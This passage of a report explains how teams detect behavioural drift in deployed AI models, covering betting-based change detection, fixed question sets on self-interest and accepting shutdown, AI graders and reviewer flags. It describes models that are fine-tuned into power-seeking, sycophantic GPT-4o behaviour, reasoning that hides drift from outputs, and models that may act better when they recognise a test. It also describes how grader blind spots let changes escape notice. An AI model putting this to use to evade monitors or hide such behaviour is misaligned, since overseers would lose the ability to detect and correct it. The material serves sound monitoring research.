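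Because the change could have begun at any time, the program starts a new bet with one unit of money at every step and adds up the value of all the bets. In the ideal version of the game, an alarm set to sound when the total reaches 1,000 will give false alarms at least 1,000 texts apart on average. This guarantee is only approximate when the program has a limited set of older texts, but 30 were enough in the researchers' tests.

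In one test, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned the atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%. The practical method that detected this change fastest used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the reviews, and it soon settled on whether a review mentioned the atmosphere. A fixed monitor that targeted atmosphere from the start was surprisingly slow because it measured how closely each review resembled sample text about atmosphere, and this similarity was a poor measure of the real difference.

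This approach could help a transcript team that doesn't know which fault will appear next, but the restaurant test involved a large, sudden shift, and the theory assumes independent texts and a single change. Nobody has shown that the method would catch sycophancy rising slowly over several months, though the stored texts would provide a fixed baseline for comparison.

### Asking the model the same questions

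Changes in what users ask for can set off any alarm that relies on real transcripts. A team can avoid this by asking the model the same questions before and after an update. Kaplan designed a test of this kind in October 2026 and, unusually, measured how small a change it could detect.

The main part of the test has 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would decline access or resources that a task doesn't require. Another 30 questions cover whether the model accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these 60 questions comes in six wordings. The test also includes 35 harmful requests to check whether the model refuses. A separate AI model classifies the replies.

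#### Checking the test against no change

Kaplan had every version of the models answer every question twice. Both sets of answers came from the same version, so the true difference between them was zero. On self-interest, the two sets typically differed by about three percentage points. The 95% confidence interval wrongly excluded zero for two of 40 versions, the number expected by chance.

A check like this is necessary because a language model's outputs can vary even when nobody has altered the model. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts to two small models at a temperature of zero, which is supposed to remove randomness. On average, the number of different answers was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. The study compared words, not meanings, so many of these differences may have been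 only in wording.

In Kaplan's study, readings of the same unmodified model also differed by up to about three points between servers, so a team that moves its model to new servers could mistake that difference for drift.

#### Checking it against known harm

To check whether the test could detect real drift, Kaplan applied it to the models described earlier, which were trained on partly harmful medical advice. The table shows how far the share of acceptable answers about self-interest fell in Qwen3.5-9B, the one that could reason before answering, compared with the same model trained only on correct advice.

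| Harmful share of the training data | Fall when the model reasoned first | Fall with reasoning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 points | 5 points |
| 50% | 1 point | 15 points |
| 75% | 1 point | 30 points |
| 90% | 9 points | 36 points |
| 100% | 12 points | 43 points |

With reasoning on, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about three points in self-interest. With reasoning off, the model's answers varied more, and the fall had to be about 6.5 to 8 points for the same chance of detection. For the 35 harmful requests, it had to be 11 to 23 points. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

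The test was thus most precise in the setting where it missed the most. At a harmful share of 75%, brief reasoning of about 256 tokens (word fragments) was enough to hide roughly four-fifths of the change. A team that tests only the normal setting can get a precise but misleading result of "no change", so Kaplan recommends testing both ways.

An overall score can also hide a change. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, training on harmful advice lowered the overall score by 2.6 points (confidence interval −8.2 to +2.4), but acceptable answers about self-interest fell by about 18 points. The run was small, and the fall was 12 points when Kaplan repeated the test with new questions, but that is still far larger than the fall in the overall score. A team should chart each kind of behaviour separately, even though more charts mean more false alarms or longer delays.

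A model may recognise fixed questions as a test and behave better, a problem that real transcripts don't have. Two AI judges rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like a test. The questions that looked most like a test showed no less drift than the others. This is reassuring for accidental drift, but not for a model that deliberately hides its behaviour, which the study didn't examine.

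### AI graders as the source of scores

Charts like these need thousands of scores, more than most teams can afford to get from people. AI graders can supply them, and they don't tire. Anthropic's classifier blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however long a session had lasted. Graders can also be very consistent. Kaplan's classifier gave 98.5% of 600 replies the same label when it labelled them again. The classifier contributed only 2% to 16% of the variation in Kaplan's comparisons, so asking more questions would improve precision more than finding a better grader.

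A grader's standard can still change overnight, because the grader is a language model that its provider may update. On a chart, the update would look just like the arrival of a new reviewer with a different criterion. A team can prevent this by keeping its own copy of an open model. If it has to switch versions, it should first have both score the same stored transcripts, as in a handover between reviewers. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey that drew on 373 studies, calls for long-term comparisons that use locked versions. It also warns that AI grading adds uncertainty unless people or task results provide a check.

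#### Graders that don't follow the rubric

Consistent scores are no use if they don't depend on what the grader reads. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested for this dependence using medical conversations. For each scoring criterion, one model wrote one answer meant to meet it and one meant to violate it. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, graded both. It changed its verdict in the expected direction in only 37.7% of 493 pairs.

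The researchers also reversed the criterion without changing the answer, so a pass should have become a fail and vice versa. The grader changed its verdict as expected for 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's.

Some of the answers and reversed criteria may not have worked as intended, although the researchers checked their quality by hand. The grader was also small and is now old, so a current one would probably do much better. The method is still a useful check, since any team can write pairs of good and bad replies and test whether its grader can tell them apart.

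#### Do constant errors cancel?

A grader that makes mistakes could still be good enough to detect drift. Kaplan argues that if the grader has the same biases before and after a change, they cancel in the comparison. By this argument, the grader doesn't have to be as capable as the model it grades.

This is only partly true. The earlier formula for the flag rate also applies to a grader, with H as the share of bad replies it catches and F as the share of good replies it wrongly marks as bad. If both stay the same, then

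measured change = (H − F) × true change

Errors that add the same amount to both measurements cancel out, but missed problems make the change look smaller. Kaplan's classifier of medical advice recognised 77% of answers known to be harmful and never mislabelled a correct one. With such a grader, a rise in harmful answers from 10% to 20% would look like a rise from 7.7% to 15.4%, which is about a quarter smaller. For the grader that Bagaria and colleagues tested with pairs of answers, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate (H − F) can't have been higher than 0.377, so a true change of ten percentage points would have looked like 3.8 points at most.

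The bigger difficulty is that a grader's error rate can change when the replies change, even if the grader itself stays the same. Suppose an update to the model makes harmful advice more subtle, so the grader catches 50% of it instead of 77%. If harmful answers also rose from 10% to 15.4% of replies, the measured rate would stay at 7.7% and the chart would not show the increase.

Asking the same version every question twice can't reveal this problem, because both sets contain the same kind of replies and the grader's errors will match. Kaplan acknowledges that a change could fall entirely within the grader's blind spots, but a partial overlap is enough to hide much of it. To check, a team would have people judge samples from before and after the update without knowing which is which, then calculate the grader's H and F for each set.

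The risk is probably greatest when the grader and the model come from the same developer. If the same kind of training makes the model more flattering and the grader more tolerant of flattery, the scores won't show the change. Kaplan used a classifier from a different family of models, a sensible precaution, although models from different developers may still share some weaknesses.

### Alarms based on human flags

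An alarm based on reviewers' flags responds to changes in the reviewers as well as in the AI system. In the earlier example, the flag rate rose from 11.4% to 12.8% whether problems doubled or the reviewer became slightly more willing to flag, so a CUSUM designed to catch that rise would respond the same way in both cases. If problems doubled while the reviewer became much more tolerant, the CUSUM's running total would stay close to zero.

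Raw flags also reveal drift slowly, because most of them are mistaken. If the chart is set to give one false alarm every 16,000 transcripts, a CUSUM on raw flags would take about 2,100 transcripts to detect the doubling. It would take about 550 if someone rechecked every flag and the chart counted only confirmed problems. Rechecking 114 flags per 1,000 transcripts is much less work than reading another 1,500 transcripts.

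Since rechecking doesn't remove reviewer drift, the team can keep a second chart for the scores on its hidden reference transcripts. If both charts move, the reviewers have probably changed. If only the chart of new transcripts moves, the AI system or its users are more likely to have changed. With perhaps 20 references a week, though, the second chart will take much longer than the first to show a change.

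### After an alarm

Xie lists several possible responses to an alarm, including recalibrating the system, falling back on another one, asking people to review the outputs, and suspending a feature. The right choice depends on what changed and whether it was harmful, and the alarm alone isn't enough to determine either.

An improvement can also trigger an alarm. Zhou and colleagues tried their method at a hospital system in San Francisco, where an AI tool drafts notes that doctors then edit. They used notes from the 60 days before and after a known update in the rheumatology department. Their adaptive methods detected the change much sooner than the fixed ones. After the update, doctors made fewer edits to restructure the notes or remove unnecessary material.

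Fewer edits could mean that the drafts had improved or that the doctors had stopped checking them as carefully, and the editing figures alone were not enough to tell which. The researchers mention automation bias as a possible cause of such shifts. A real improvement is more likely here, because many of the rheumatologists said that the notes had become better organised and less cluttered, and the drafts were measurably more concise.

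Measurements inside the model have a similar limitation. Kaplan also tracked activity in Qwen that researchers associate with power-seeking. This activity rose steadily with the share of harmful training data, even when reasoning kept the change out of the model's answers. But an alarm based on it would also have gone off for harmless training, because training on correct advice alone had shifted the activity about twice as far as the harmful content then did, without making the model's answers about self-interest any worse.

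A chart that raises no alarm is weak evidence about anything it doesn't measure. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy when it released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, so no threshold could have raised an alarm about it. The betting method can detect more kinds of change because it doesn't need a list of faults, but it can find only changes that show up in the texts. It would miss a change that the model's reasoning keeps out of its answers.
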